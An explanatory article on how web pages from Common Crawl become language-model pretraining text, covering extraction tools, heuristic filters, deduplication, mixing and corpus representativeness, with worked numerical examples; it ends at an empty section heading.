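# Curating web text for AI training, from cleaning rules to deliberate sampling

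## How crawled pages become training text, and what a representative corpus would be

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. Developers take a huge body of text, called the corpus, and adjust the model little by little so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length, use far less text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and used 100 billion in the next stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company Reflection pretrained a larger model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens.

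Text on that scale comes mostly from the web. In the Olmo 3 corpus, 76% of the tokens come from web pages collected by Common Crawl, and most of the rest come from academic PDFs and program code. Common Crawl is a nonprofit, founded in 2007, whose crawler saves copies of web pages and which gives those copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and that 0.7 billion of its addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of this archive.

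The archive is a sample of the web, chosen partly by how pages link to one another, and it captures many pages more than once. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides, reports that by early 2023 the archive held 240 billion page captures from 70 billion distinct addresses, an average of more than three per address.

The pool is all the crawled text a team starts with, before any filtering. Curation means deciding which parts of the pool the model trains on, and how often.

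### From pool to corpus

Most teams extract the text, apply cleaning rules, remove copies, score what remains and mix it. *FLUX* (2026), which describes one recent pipeline, calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous". Olmo 3 is a good example because its developers published the data and the counts at each step.

The first step is to extract the text from each page. Common Crawl stores each page as the server sent it, with all its code, and also offers a plain-text version. In compressed form, the raw files of the August 2026 crawl take up 84.78 tebibytes and the plain-text files take up 5.84. Most large pipelines still start from the raw pages, because running their own extraction gives developers more control over what counts as main text and what counts as boilerplate (menus, adverts, footers and notices).

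The next step is to apply heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules with fixed thresholds for keeping or discarding a page. Ettinger and colleagues blocked addresses on a list of spam and adult sites, then dropped pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily or contained common spam phrases. They then used a small classifier to identify each page's language and kept only English pages. This stage removed 84.6% of the documents, for a retention rate (the share kept) of 15.4%, though much of the removed text may have been good text in other languages.

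Deduplication, the removal of exact copies and near-copies, cut the remainder by another three quarters.

| Olmo 3 web data | Documents left | Kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Captures in 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | |
| After heuristic filters | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 99% |

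Scoring and mixing rank and weight pages, whereas the earlier rules only accept or reject them. A quality classifier is a small model trained on examples to give each page a score, and the examples labeled good are its reference set. For Olmo 3, these were mostly question-and-answer and chat collections, with ordinary web pages as the contrast. A second classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics. Ettinger and colleagues then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, giving 480 bins to draw from.

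The last step sets the mixture, the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. A domain here is a part of the corpus defined by topic, format or field, not by website address. The developers can take only a few pages from one bin and repeat the pages in another several times. The web part of the final Olmo 3 corpus holds 3.15 billion documents, so at most about one capture in eighty reached the model.

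Other teams vary the order, and this makes their retention rates hard to compare. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 sequence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, removed exact copies first, which took 184.9 billion documents down to 41.4 billion before any rule about the text had run. They calculate that a conventional rule set would then have kept 32.6% of the pages that remained, about twice the Olmo 3 figure. That does not make the conventional rules gentler. By that point the copies and the non-English pages were already gone, whereas the Olmo 3 rules met both. (Li and colleagues in fact used looser rules, and kept 87.3%.)

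### How researchers test a curation choice

The usual way to compare two corpora is to train a model on each, with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, because nobody can tell by reading samples which will train the better model. Apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the data.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared training mixtures using models with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each training run, they drew 29 billion tokens from a cleaned corpus of 200 billion. One run kept the corpus's existing proportions, and others used mixtures of topics and formats they had tuned. The best of these mixtures raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%.

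Models can be compared by their loss or by their downstream performance, meaning how well they do on tasks and benchmarks. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. It is often given in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. For example, a model that gives a probability of 1/256 to a four-byte text scores 8 bits over 4 bytes, or 2 bits per byte.

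Comparing corpora by loss can mislead, because the result depends on which text the model has to predict. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will tend to predict articles well and conversations badly. Some researchers therefore measure loss only on the correct answers to benchmark questions, as Wettig and colleagues did when they tuned their mixtures.

Three benchmarks turn up in nearly every such comparison:

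- MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. It rewards broad factual knowledge.
- HellaSwag gives the start of an everyday scene or a how-to text and four possible continuations, of which one is real. Its makers chose the wrong endings for their power to fool language models, and the task is meant to measure common sense.
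- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of school science questions in an easy set and a harder "challenge" set.

These tests are old, and finished models do very well on some of them; the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think gets 86.4% on MMLU. Curation research still uses them because its test models are so small. The baseline model of Wettig and colleagues scored 30.3% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and the tuned mixture raised that to 32.7%, a gain small enough to be easy to over-read. The researchers had also tuned the mixture for MMLU and HellaSwag, although on separate questions, so the other seven benchmarks are the fairer check. Results on those were good but uneven. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on the easy ARC set and 4.8 on the harder one, but fell by 0.6 on a test of social common sense.

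Ettinger and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Small models perform at chance level on many mathematics, code and multiple-choice tasks, and small differences between scores are hard to tell from noise. They averaged over groups of similar tasks, dropped the noisiest tasks and, for the smallest models, replaced accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers. These changes make the comparisons steadier, but they don't show how well results from a model of a billion parameters or fewer carry over to one several hundred times the size. Most of the evidence on curation relies on the assumption that they do.

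### Representative of what?

A filter that removes most of the web may leave text that no longer represents it. Linguists have long faced this problem because they draw conclusions from the corpora they build. Douglas Biber's *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993) is the standard treatment. *Corpus representativeness and balance*, a textbook unit that reprints part of it, describes his ideas as generally accepted.

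Biber defines representativeness as the extent to which a sample covers "the full range of variability in a population". He considers size less important than people assume. In his view, compilers first have to define the population, including which texts belong to it and what categories it divides into, because otherwise there is no way to judge whether a corpus is representative. They then need a sampling frame, a list of the population's members from which to draw. The compilers of the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, for instance, defined their population as all English texts published in the United Kingdom in 1961, used a national bibliography and a press guide as their lists, split the texts into fifteen categories and sampled at random within each.

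A web corpus fails this test because no list of all web pages exists, and the archive used in its place is itself a sample. It is still possible to ask the narrower question of how closely the make-up of a corpus matches that of a named target. People use four different targets, often without saying which one they mean.

One possible target is the web as crawled, meaning that the corpus has the same proportions as the pool. This target is the easiest to measure but the least obviously worthwhile. For example, 67% of the Olmo 3 documents that passed the cleaning rules were exact copies of others, and a corpus that matched the pool would keep those copies in the same proportion.

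**The people who write.** In this sense, a corpus is representative when each group of writers has the same share of the text as it has of the population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most people whose writing fills web corpora do not know it, and that developers' values enter through the way they define quality. Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992) distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive; a newspaper, for example, has few writers and many readers. Most people rarely write anything long, and much of what they produce is conversation and letters, which a crawler of public pages hardly reaches.

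**The range of subjects.** A corpus meets this target when every field, however rare online, has enough text to learn from. Of the four targets, this is the closest to Biber's idea, since he favours dividing the population into categories and making sure each one is included. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) describes technical content and low-resource languages (those with little digital text) as dramatically under-represented on the web, so crawling alone does not meet this target.

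A training corpus should resemble the text the model will have to read and write in use. *Corpus Representativeness* (Egbert, Biber and Gray, 2022) gives some support to this view by making the research goal the foundation of representativeness. A developer's goal is a capable model, so by analogy the starting point should be the tasks the model will face.

These targets conflict, and an ordinary pipeline step such as deduplication can serve one at the expense of another. Removing copies makes a corpus less representative of the web as crawled, but probably more representative of the people who write, because each text then counts about once, however often other sites have copied it. Copying is also a rough sign of readership, so a linguist studying the language people receive might want to keep some copies. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that heavily copied pages tend to be better,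 and they accept that removing copies loses this signal.

One collection of mathematical web pages made up about 0.4% of the tokens in the cleaned material for Olmo 3, but 2.6% of the final mixture, because the developers used it more than four times over. This makes the corpus more representative of the range of subjects and the tasks, but less representative of people and pages, since few people write mathematics and few pages contain it. Keeping only English text makes the corpus less representative of subjects, and also of people if that means the world's writers. It makes sense only for tasks in English.

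A corpus meant to represent "the tasks" depends on which tasks someone chooses to list, and most published lists are lists of benchmarks. Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture for MMLU and the best for HellaSwag, and got two quite different corpora. The MMLU mixture was heavy in science and technology, followed by history and health, with a good deal of academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The HellaSwag mixture favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all tutorials.

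The linguist John Sinclair thought representativeness was a shaky but unavoidable notion (Sinclair 2004, in *Corpus and Text*), and that seems about right for web corpora. Nobody can check a claim that a corpus is representative unless the claim specifies what the corpus is meant to represent.

### What a filter does to each domain's share

Whichever target one picks, checking it needs a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that domain *d* has a share *p_d* of the pool, and that a filter keeps a fraction *r_d* of it. In a pool of *T* tokens the domain starts with *p_d · T* tokens and ends with *p_d · r_d · T*. Adding up what is left of every domain gives the size of the filtered corpus, and *T* cancels in the division:

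share of *d* after filtering = (*p_d · r_d*) / (sum of *p_i · r_i* over all domains *i*)

Suppose a pool is 90% general text and 10% technical text. A filter that keeps 30% of the general text and 15% of the technical text would reduce the technical share to about 5%.

- General text left: 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 of the pool.
- Technical text left: 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 of the pool.
- Everything left: 0.27 + 0.015 = 0.285 of the pool.
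- Technical share afterwards: 0.015 / 0.285 = 5.3%.

Technical text has fallen from 10% of the corpus to about 5.3%, a change that the overall retention rate of 28.5% does not show. The change in share depends only on the ratio between the retention rates for technical text and for everything else. If the filter had kept 30% of technical text and 60% of the rest, twice as much text would have survived, but the technical share would still be 5.3%. If it had kept 15% of both, the share would have stayed at 10%. A domain can even lose most of its text and still increase its share if the others lose a larger fraction of theirs.

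Losses compound when several filters share a bias. Suppose a quality classifier then keeps half of the remaining general text but only a quarter of the remaining technical text. The overall survival rates fall to 15% and 3.75%, and the technical share drops to 2.7%. Li and colleagues say that cleaning, deduplication and sampling in existing pipelines all depend on the same quality signal and so repeat the same bias. Mixing can restore a domain's share: in the first example, using each surviving technical page twice brings the domain back to 10% (0.03 / 0.30). But the removed pages are still missing, and the model trains on repeats where it might have trained on new pages.

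The shares and the retention rates must use the same unit. If *p_d* is measured in tokens, *r_d* must be the share of tokens kept. The choice matters because a rule that mostly removes short pages removes a much larger share of pages than of tokens. The formula also assumes that someone labelled the pool by domain before filtering it. Li and colleagues did this to see what each later step removed. A team that labels only the pages left after filtering learns the final shares but can't tell how the filters changed them.

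## Separating a page's main text from its menus and adverts

A crawler saves a page as HTML, which mixes the text with tags that mark what each piece is and how a browser should display it. The file also contains scripts, styling, hidden elements, menus and notices. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 44,590 tokens of HTML per page across 7,809 pages, against about 2,345 tokens of main text. On those averages, about 95% of the saved tokens are not main text.

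HTML has tags for marking articles and menus, but many sites don't use them. They put code and tables into generic containers, or use the table tag to arrange the whole page into columns. An extractor, the program that pulls out the main text, therefore has to rely on other signs to identify it.

### Deciding block by block

Most of the large open corpora use one of three extractors, which *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares. jusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, link density (the share of its text inside links) and share of stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of" that fill ordinary prose. Trafilatura uses a longer series of rules meant to keep lists, tables and comments as well as full sentences, and it can fall back on other extractors, including jusText. Resiliparse applies simple rules about tags and text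 patterns and is designed for speed.

Consider an invented page from a hobbyist's weather site that explains wind chill.

| Block on the page | Words | In links | Stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu: "Home Forecasts Gear Contact" | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Paragraph explaining wind chill | 90 | 0% | 40% |
| Table of wind speeds and wind-chill temperatures | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Three-line Python function that does the sum | 16 | 0% | 0% |
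| Reader's comment: "Works for me, thanks!" | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Notice: "We use cookies to improve your visit. By reading on you accept our cookie policy." | 15 | 13% | 47% |

Menus are easy to reject and paragraphs are easy to keep. Tables and code functions are harder because, like menus, they can be short and contain no stop words. jusText would probably drop such tables and functions. Li, Gardner and colleagues found that it generally removes tables altogether and often leaves out code.

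The cookie notice poses the opposite problem, since it consists of ordinary sentences with few links. In the table, only its length distinguishes it from a short paragraph. A rule about tags can still catch it if the site's author put it in a container with a descriptive name, such as "cookie-banner". When Liu and colleagues simplified pages for their own extractor, they kept these container names and removed every other attribute.

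Trafilatura would try to keep the table and the comment. It rewrites tables in Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates columns with vertical bars, but sometimes loses the contents of the cells. Resiliparse puts spaces between the cells and sometimes runs two columns together. Both tools keep some code, but Trafilatura tends to collapse line breaks and strip indentation. Python relies on these, so the three-line function would come out as a single line that no longer runs.

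### Cleaning line by line

Some pipelines remove the tags first, then clean the text one line at a time. To train their T5 model, Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl's plain-text files, which still contain much of each page's boilerplate. They kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark that closes a sentence. On the weather page, this rule removes the menu, the table and the function. It would also remove a headline, and it keeps the cookie notice, which ends in a full stop. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, note that later analyses found C4's fixed rules had also removed valid text.

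*FLUX* deletes lines of fewer than two words, lines mostly in capitals, counts of likes and shares, trails of page names separated by arrows, cookie notices and lines that contain only a date. If these deletions remove more than 5% of a page's words, it discards the whole page.

Even narrow rules can go wrong when applied to another tool's output. Li, Gardner and colleagues show a medical journal article in which Resiliparse put table entries on separate lines. The FLUX rule on short lines would delete every one-word cell from text in that form. If those cells made up more than a twentieth of the words, the whole article would be discarded too.

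### What extraction damages

Equations are hard to extract because many sites draw them with a script. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *AICC* that extractors often reduce such formulas to raw typesetting commands or remove them. Extractors have the same trouble with lists as with tables, since a list of parts or ingredients has short items and few stop words. Comments and forum threads are hard to tell from the clutter around them. Liu and colleagues scored extractors from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences their output shared with text that people had marked as main content. On conversational pages, Trafilatura scored 0.58, Resiliparse 0.54 and jusText 0.52.

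An extractor that relies on stop words also works only for particular languages. jusText can run only once a page's language is known, and *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open corpus, reports that jusText cannot handle Chinese or Japanese because they do not put spaces between words. The corpus's builders had chosen jusText by looking at samples of its output because they lacked the resources for a proper comparison.

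Extraction works worst on pages whose content is mostly visual. If the weather site had published its figures as a chart, the numbers would be in an image file and the HTML would hold at most a caption, which a length rule may reject. An extractor also cannot reproduce the page as a reader would see it, because Common Crawl typically stores the HTML without the style sheets that control its appearance.

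### How much the choice of extractor matters

Any of the three extractors is much better than none. Gowtham and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens from each extractor and from Common Crawl's plain-text files, after only light filtering. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 44.7% for jusText, 44.3% for Trafilatura, 44.0% for Resiliparse and 40.6% for the plain-text files. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the public DCLM corpus and pipeline, found that the plain-text files were at least twice as long as the output of Trafilatura or Resiliparse, with many extra lines of menus and copyright notices. DCLM's builders chose Resiliparse, which kept about 10% more text than Trafilatura and ran about eight times as fast.

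The differences in benchmark scores between Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText are small enough that they could be due to chance. Li, Gardner and colleagues changed only the extractor and kept all of DCLM's later steps fixed. They trained a one-billion-parameter model three times on text from Resiliparse and three times on text from Trafilatura. On DCLM's combined benchmark score, the Resiliparse models averaged 28.3 (standard deviation 0.7) and the Trafilatura models 28.6 (standard deviation 1.0). In single runs with seven billion parameters, Resiliparse scored 42.6, Trafilatura 41.9 and jusText 41.2.

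The corpora behind these similar scores are very different. Only 39% of the pages that passed DCLM's filters with at least one extractor passed with more than one. The filters run on the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing table can push a page across a threshold. Deduplication adds to the difference because it may keep different copies of an article in different runs. But when the researchers pooled the three corpora and removed near-copies again, they lost only 7–8% of the tokens, so deduplication explains only a small part of the difference.

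The differences also depend on the site. For 26.7% of websites with at least fifty surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. Even before any selection rule runs, then, the choice of extractor affects how many pages of some kinds are kept, and a team that uses only one extractor cannot observe this effect.

Pooling the outputs recovers much of this text. With slightly looser thresholds for two of the extractors, the pooled corpus held 71% more tokens than Resiliparse's output alone, or 58% more after the extra round of deduplication, and models trained on it scored about the same. The extra text raised scores when data was scarce. With only a quarter of the original pool, a model trained on Resiliparse text repeated it 15 times and scored 30.8, while one trained on the pooled text repeated it about 9 times and scored 33.5. With the full pool, this advantage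 nearly disappeared.

General benchmarks contain few tables, so their scores barely show whether an extractor has destroyed the tables in a page. To test this directly, Li, Gardner and colleagues collected pages with genuine data tables and mixed them into ordinary web text, with the table pages making up 20% of the tokens. They then tested seven-billion-parameter models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

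| Extractor for the pages with tables | Score on table questions |
|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
| No such pages, twice as much training | 1.1 |

This is the clearest effect of extraction in any of these experiments. It held for nearly every way of laying out the test tables, including the Markdown layout that Trafilatura itself produces. The researchers could not say whether the cause was the layout, missing cells or the way each tool handled the text around the table. All these scores are low, but the pages also helped a stronger model. Adding Resiliparse's version of the pages to the last stage of pretraining for DCLM's own seven-billion-parameter model raised its score from 5.0 to 22.4, compared with 29.3 for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

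The results for code are more mixed. The researchers again changed the last stage of a seven-billion-parameter model's pretraining, and tested the model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Adding web pages with code raised the score from 22.5 to 25.0 when the pages were extracted with Resiliparse and to 24.0 with Trafilatura, but lowered it to 21.4 with jusText. The extra pages did not help models trained from scratch, whichever extractor was used, perhaps because the mixture already included ordinary program files.

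### Does later filtering cancel the gain?

*FLUX*, by the same team as Blu-WERP, argues that aggressive filtering can remove most of the advantage of a better extractor. The team trained models on the output of Blu-WERP, which extracts text with jusText, and DCLM, which uses Resiliparse, both right after extraction and after filtering. Blu-WERP had a measurable lead after extraction, but the two were close after filtering.

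The lead was probably small to begin with, since jusText beat Resiliparse by only 0.7 points in the team's earlier test. The two pipelines also apply different filters, so the comparison does not isolate the extractor. Blu-WERP may have lost its lead because its filters were poor. *FLUX* attributes the loss to the filters' heavy use of rules that reject whole pages.

To choose an extractor for FLUX, the team ran three on the same 10,000 crawl files and trained 530-million-parameter models on 10.6 billion tokens from each one's output.

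| Extractor | English tokens | Average score | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | 35.5 billion | 43.3 | 47.3 hours |
| Apex | 54.0 billion | 41.2 | 4.3 hours |
| Resiliparse | 54.6 billion | 40.9 | 6.6 hours |

Apex, the team's own extractor, scores each region of a page by its text density, link density and depth in the page's structure. The team adopted it even though its text scored two points lower than Trafilatura's, because it was eleven times as fast and kept 50% more text. Filtering then raised the score to 42.4, deduplication to 45.5 and a quality classifier to 48.2. Even before the classifier, FLUX scored higher than FineWeb, a corpus that starts from Trafilatura and scored 44.3 in the same test. Later steps can evidently make up for a weaker extractor, though Trafilatura's text might have kept its two-point lead if it had gone through the FLUX filters too.

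### Parsers for mathematics and code

Later steps cannot restore a formula that the extractor has deleted, so builders who care about technical text have started to write their own extractors. For Beam, Reflection ran 245 billion raw pages through a proprietary parser designed to preserve mathematics and code, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* says open-source parsers often corrupt or drop. Beam's pipeline sorts pages by subject after parsing, so losing the formulas would also make a mathematics page harder to recognise as mathematics.

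Others have adapted existing tools. Li, Gardner and colleagues list two mathematical corpora, OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath, whose makers modified Resiliparse to handle equations. For a third mathematical corpus, Nemotron-CC-Math, researchers re-extracted pages from earlier collections with Lynx, a text-only browser, then cleaned up the result with a language model. This corpus also turned out to contain many code snippets, and it improved models' code generation.

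### Extraction with a small language model

Having a language model read a page's HTML and write out the main text is slow, and the model may invent or repeat passages. Dripper, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, instead uses a model of 0.6 billion parameters only to classify parts of the page. Dripper first strips out scripts, styling and most attributes, which shortens the average page by 84%, and divides the rest into numbered blocks. The model labels each block "main" or "other". Dripper then copies the main blocks from a fuller version of the page, so the output can contain only material from that page. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 986,442 pages labelled by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

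Dripper scored 0.88 on its laboratory's own benchmark, where 1 would be a perfect match with human annotation. Trafilatura scored 0.64, Resiliparse 0.63 and jusText 0.48, while GPT-5, working on the same simplified pages, scored 0.90. Dripper's lead over Trafilatura was much smaller on an older collection of benchmarks, at 0.82 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues, at the same laboratory, measured how closely a version of this system reproduced code blocks and formulas. It scored 0.91 on code and 0.94 on formulas, compared with 0.13 and 0.61 for Trafilatura.

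Accuracy of this kind is a poor guide to how well a model will train on the text. jusText came last of the four extractors on the laboratory's benchmark, yet it gave the best-scoring model in Gowtham and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues therefore also extracted the same crawls with Dripper and with Trafilatura, filtered and deduplicated both in the same way, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 63 billion tokens of each. The Dripper model's average accuracy on thirteen benchmarks was 50.8%, and the Trafilatura model's was 49.7%.

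That result suggests that filtering does not always cancel the benefit of a better extractor, because some gain survived the standard filters. But a one-point gain is small for such a large improvement in accuracy, and it is about the size of the run-to-run variation that Li, Gardner and colleagues measured in models of the same size on other benchmarks. Most of the gain came from general-knowledge questions, with little change in reasoning or reading comprehension. None of the thirteen benchmarks directly tests tables or code, where the earlier experiments found the largest effects.

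Computing time is the main obstacle to using such a model on the whole web. Dripper processes 3.08 pages a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, so the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 crawl would take one chip about 22 years, or a thousand chips about eight days. Ma and colleagues avoid most of this work by grouping pages that a site generated from the same template. The model labels one page from each group, and a program turns its decisions into fixed rules that ordinary processors apply to the rest. By their count, Common Crawl's 300 billion documents fall into about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to run on only 0.4% of the documents.

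## Rules that keep or discard whole pages

Heuristic filters make the first large cut in the extracted text. Each one counts something on the page, such as words or repeated lines, and normally removes the whole page if the count is outside a set limit.

Most of the rules in use come from four corpora that researchers built between 2019 and 2024.

| Corpus | Rules it introduced or made standard |
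|---|---|
| C4 (Google, 2019) | Closing punctuation, at least five sentences, no curly brackets or placeholder text, no banned words |
| Gopher's web text (DeepMind, 2021) | Limits on length, word length, symbols, letters, bullet points, ellipses and repetition; required English words |
| RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute and LightOn, 2023) | Blocked and scored web addresses, a cut-off of 0.65 for the language check |
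| FineWeb (Hugging Face, 2024) | Limits on short lines and on lines without closing punctuation, a stricter limit on repeated lines |

Later builders have mostly copied these limits. *FLUX*, from 2026, still uses Gopher's thresholds unchanged and adds others on top.

### Length, words and symbols

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, gives rules for discarding pages of automatically generated text, keyword lists for search engines, and social media posts with little context or substance.

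The length rule removes any page with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024), which applies Gopher's rules to Traditional Chinese pages, gives the usual reasons. Short pages often hold little useful information, and extremely long ones are more likely to be spam and can skew the corpus.

A page's mean word length must be between 3 and 10 characters. A lower mean suggests scattered letters and codes, and a higher one suggests web addresses or words run together without spaces. Some pipelines use the median instead. The rules for Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, reject a page whose median is below 3 or above 10, according to *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-generated text. A page with sixty four-letter words and six 80-character web addresses has a mean of 10.9 and a median of 4, so only the mean rule rejects it.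 Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the mean when they reproduced Gopher's rules in *AboutMe*.

The symbol-to-word rule discards pages with a ratio above 0.1, or one symbol for every ten words. Gopher's version counts only hash signs and ellipses, which are typical of hashtag strings and cut-off previews, not other symbols such as equals signs and brackets. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) includes this restriction, but *FineWeb-zhtw* refers simply to "symbols", so a team working from its description could build a much harsher filter.

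At least 80% of a page's words must contain a letter. This removes price lists, tables of figures and garbled text. FLUX also allows at most 15% of a page's characters to be digits, 10% parentheses, 20% parts of web addresses, 25% white space and 25% anything other than letters and digits.

A page also fails if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, as in a menu or a bare list, or if more than 30% end in an ellipsis, as on a page of "read more" previews.

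### Required words and repeated text

Gopher's rules also require at least two of eight stop words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's methods to other languages, points out that a lack of stop words suggests that the page has no real sentences or that the language check misidentified its language, though their presence is no sign of quality. FLUX requires stop words to make up at least 20% of the page.

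DeepMind's researchers removed repetitive pages because they tend to contain little information and may encourage language models' tendency to get stuck repeating themselves. They set limits at several scales because a page can repeat a short phrase constantly or a long passage a few times. Repeated lines may make up at most 30% of all lines and 20% of all characters, and the same limits apply to paragraphs.

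The remaining repetition limits use n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The most common two-word run may cover at most 20% of a page's characters, the most common three-word run 18%, and the most common four-word run 16%. For example, a 1,500-letter travel page breaks the first limit if it uses the 12-letter phrase "cheap flights" more than 25 times. For longer runs, the rules add up all the runs that occur more than once. Repeated five-word runs may cover at most 15% of the characters, and the limit falls by one percentage point for each extra word, down to 10% for ten-word runs.

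DeepMind's researchers considered ranking pages by the probability an existing language model assigned to them. They decided against it partly because models assign high probability to repetitive text, so the ranking would have favoured some of the pages the researchers most wanted to remove.

### Rules chosen by experiment

Dataset builders wrote most of the early rules after reading samples of text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested their rules by training models. For each version of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters, usually on about 28 billion tokens, and averaged the two models' scores.

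FineWeb began with C4's rules. Requiring closing punctuation on every line raised the HellaSwag score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The remaining rules together removed about 7% and gave a higher score than the punctuation rule alone. They drop pages with a curly bracket (2.8% of tokens) or unsuitable word lengths (4.3%), along with placeholder text and notices about cookies or JavaScript (less than 0.5% each). FineWeb adopted all of C4's rules except the punctuation rule.

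To find new rules, the researchers compared two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which had already proved worse for training. They measured more than fifty statistics on both and looked for ranges of values that were more common in the worse version. This gave 16 candidate rules, three of which clearly improved the models.

| FineWeb's rule: remove the page if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
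| 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
| 67% or more of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% |

The three rules together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. That gain is small given that each version had only two runs, but the benefit also appeared in longer runs of 350 billion tokens. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, regardless of how much text its filter removed, so the scores do not reflect the disadvantage of a smaller corpus.

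Ettinger and colleagues tested sentence-level rules from *MADLAD-400* (2023), a multilingual corpus, and found that only two of them improved the Olmo 3 data. One flags sentences with many capitalised words, and the other flags sentences containing strings that *MADLAD-400* calls "cursed", including placeholder Latin, vertical bars at the end of a sentence, and words with a space after every letter. The filter discards a page if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least 20% of its sentences are flagged.

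### A page of lecture notes

Suppose a lecturer posts notes on the slopes of straight lines, and the extracted text has 400 words, counting anything between two spaces as a word. Of these, 240 are ordinary prose and 160 are pieces of formulas. The formula "f(x) = 3x + 2" counts as five words, and only "f(x)" and "3x" contain a letter. If the other formulas have the same proportion, 64 of the 160 pieces have letters, so 304 of the 400 words contain letters.

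FLUX applies Gopher's rules in the order below and stops at the first failure.

| Rule | Limit | The lecture notes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 to 100,000 | 400 | Pass |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters | 3.7 | Pass |
| Hash signs and ellipses per word | At most 0.1 | 8 / 400 = 0.02 | Pass |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | At most 90% | 10 of 50 = 20% | Pass |
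| Lines that end in an ellipsis | At most 30% | 1 of 50 = 2% | Pass |
| Words that contain a letter | At least 80% | 304 / 400 = 76% | Reject |

The page would have passed with another 80 words of prose, since 384 words out of 480 is exactly 80%. A page with formulas like these fails when they make up more than a third of its words, however good the explanation around them. This is one way the standard rules discard technical text.

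The outcome also depends on the extractor. If it deleted the formulas, the remaining 240 words of prose would pass every rule but no longer make sense as lecture notes. Another extractor might keep the formulas as typesetting commands such as "\frac{1}{2}". These contain letters, so the notes might pass the letter rule, but they would be discarded under a C4 rule, kept by FineWeb, that removes any page with a curly bracket.

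### Identifying the language

Builders of an English corpus also need to find the English pages, and most use fastText, a small and very fast classifier. It breaks words into short runs of characters, such as "ght", which is common in English, or "sch", which is common in German. During training, it learns a list of numbers for each run. To classify a page, it averages the lists for all the runs on the page and converts the average into a score for each language, with the scores adding up to 1. The version that most pipelines use covers 176 languages and was trained on Wikipedia.

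The builders then choose a cut-off score. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, set it at 0.65, as do FineWeb and Olmo 3. Penedo and colleagues observe that a page whose best score is below 0.65 usually contains no natural text, so the language check also works as a rough quality filter. Lucy and colleagues similarly found that pages with low English scores were often lists of product names or specifications. A page that mixes languages can also fail, because its score is split between them.

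C4's builders used a different tool, langdetect, and required a score of at least 0.99. That cut-off isn't directly comparable to fastText's 0.65, because Lucy and colleagues found that langdetect gives most pages either a very high or a very low score, while fastText's scores vary more gradually. In their sample, which included only pages scoring above 0.5 on fastText, the lowest tenth scored below 0.68. Raising the fastText cut-off from 0.5, the value used for CuraWeb, to 0.65 would therefore remove a little under a tenth of such pages.

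### Blocked addresses and banned words

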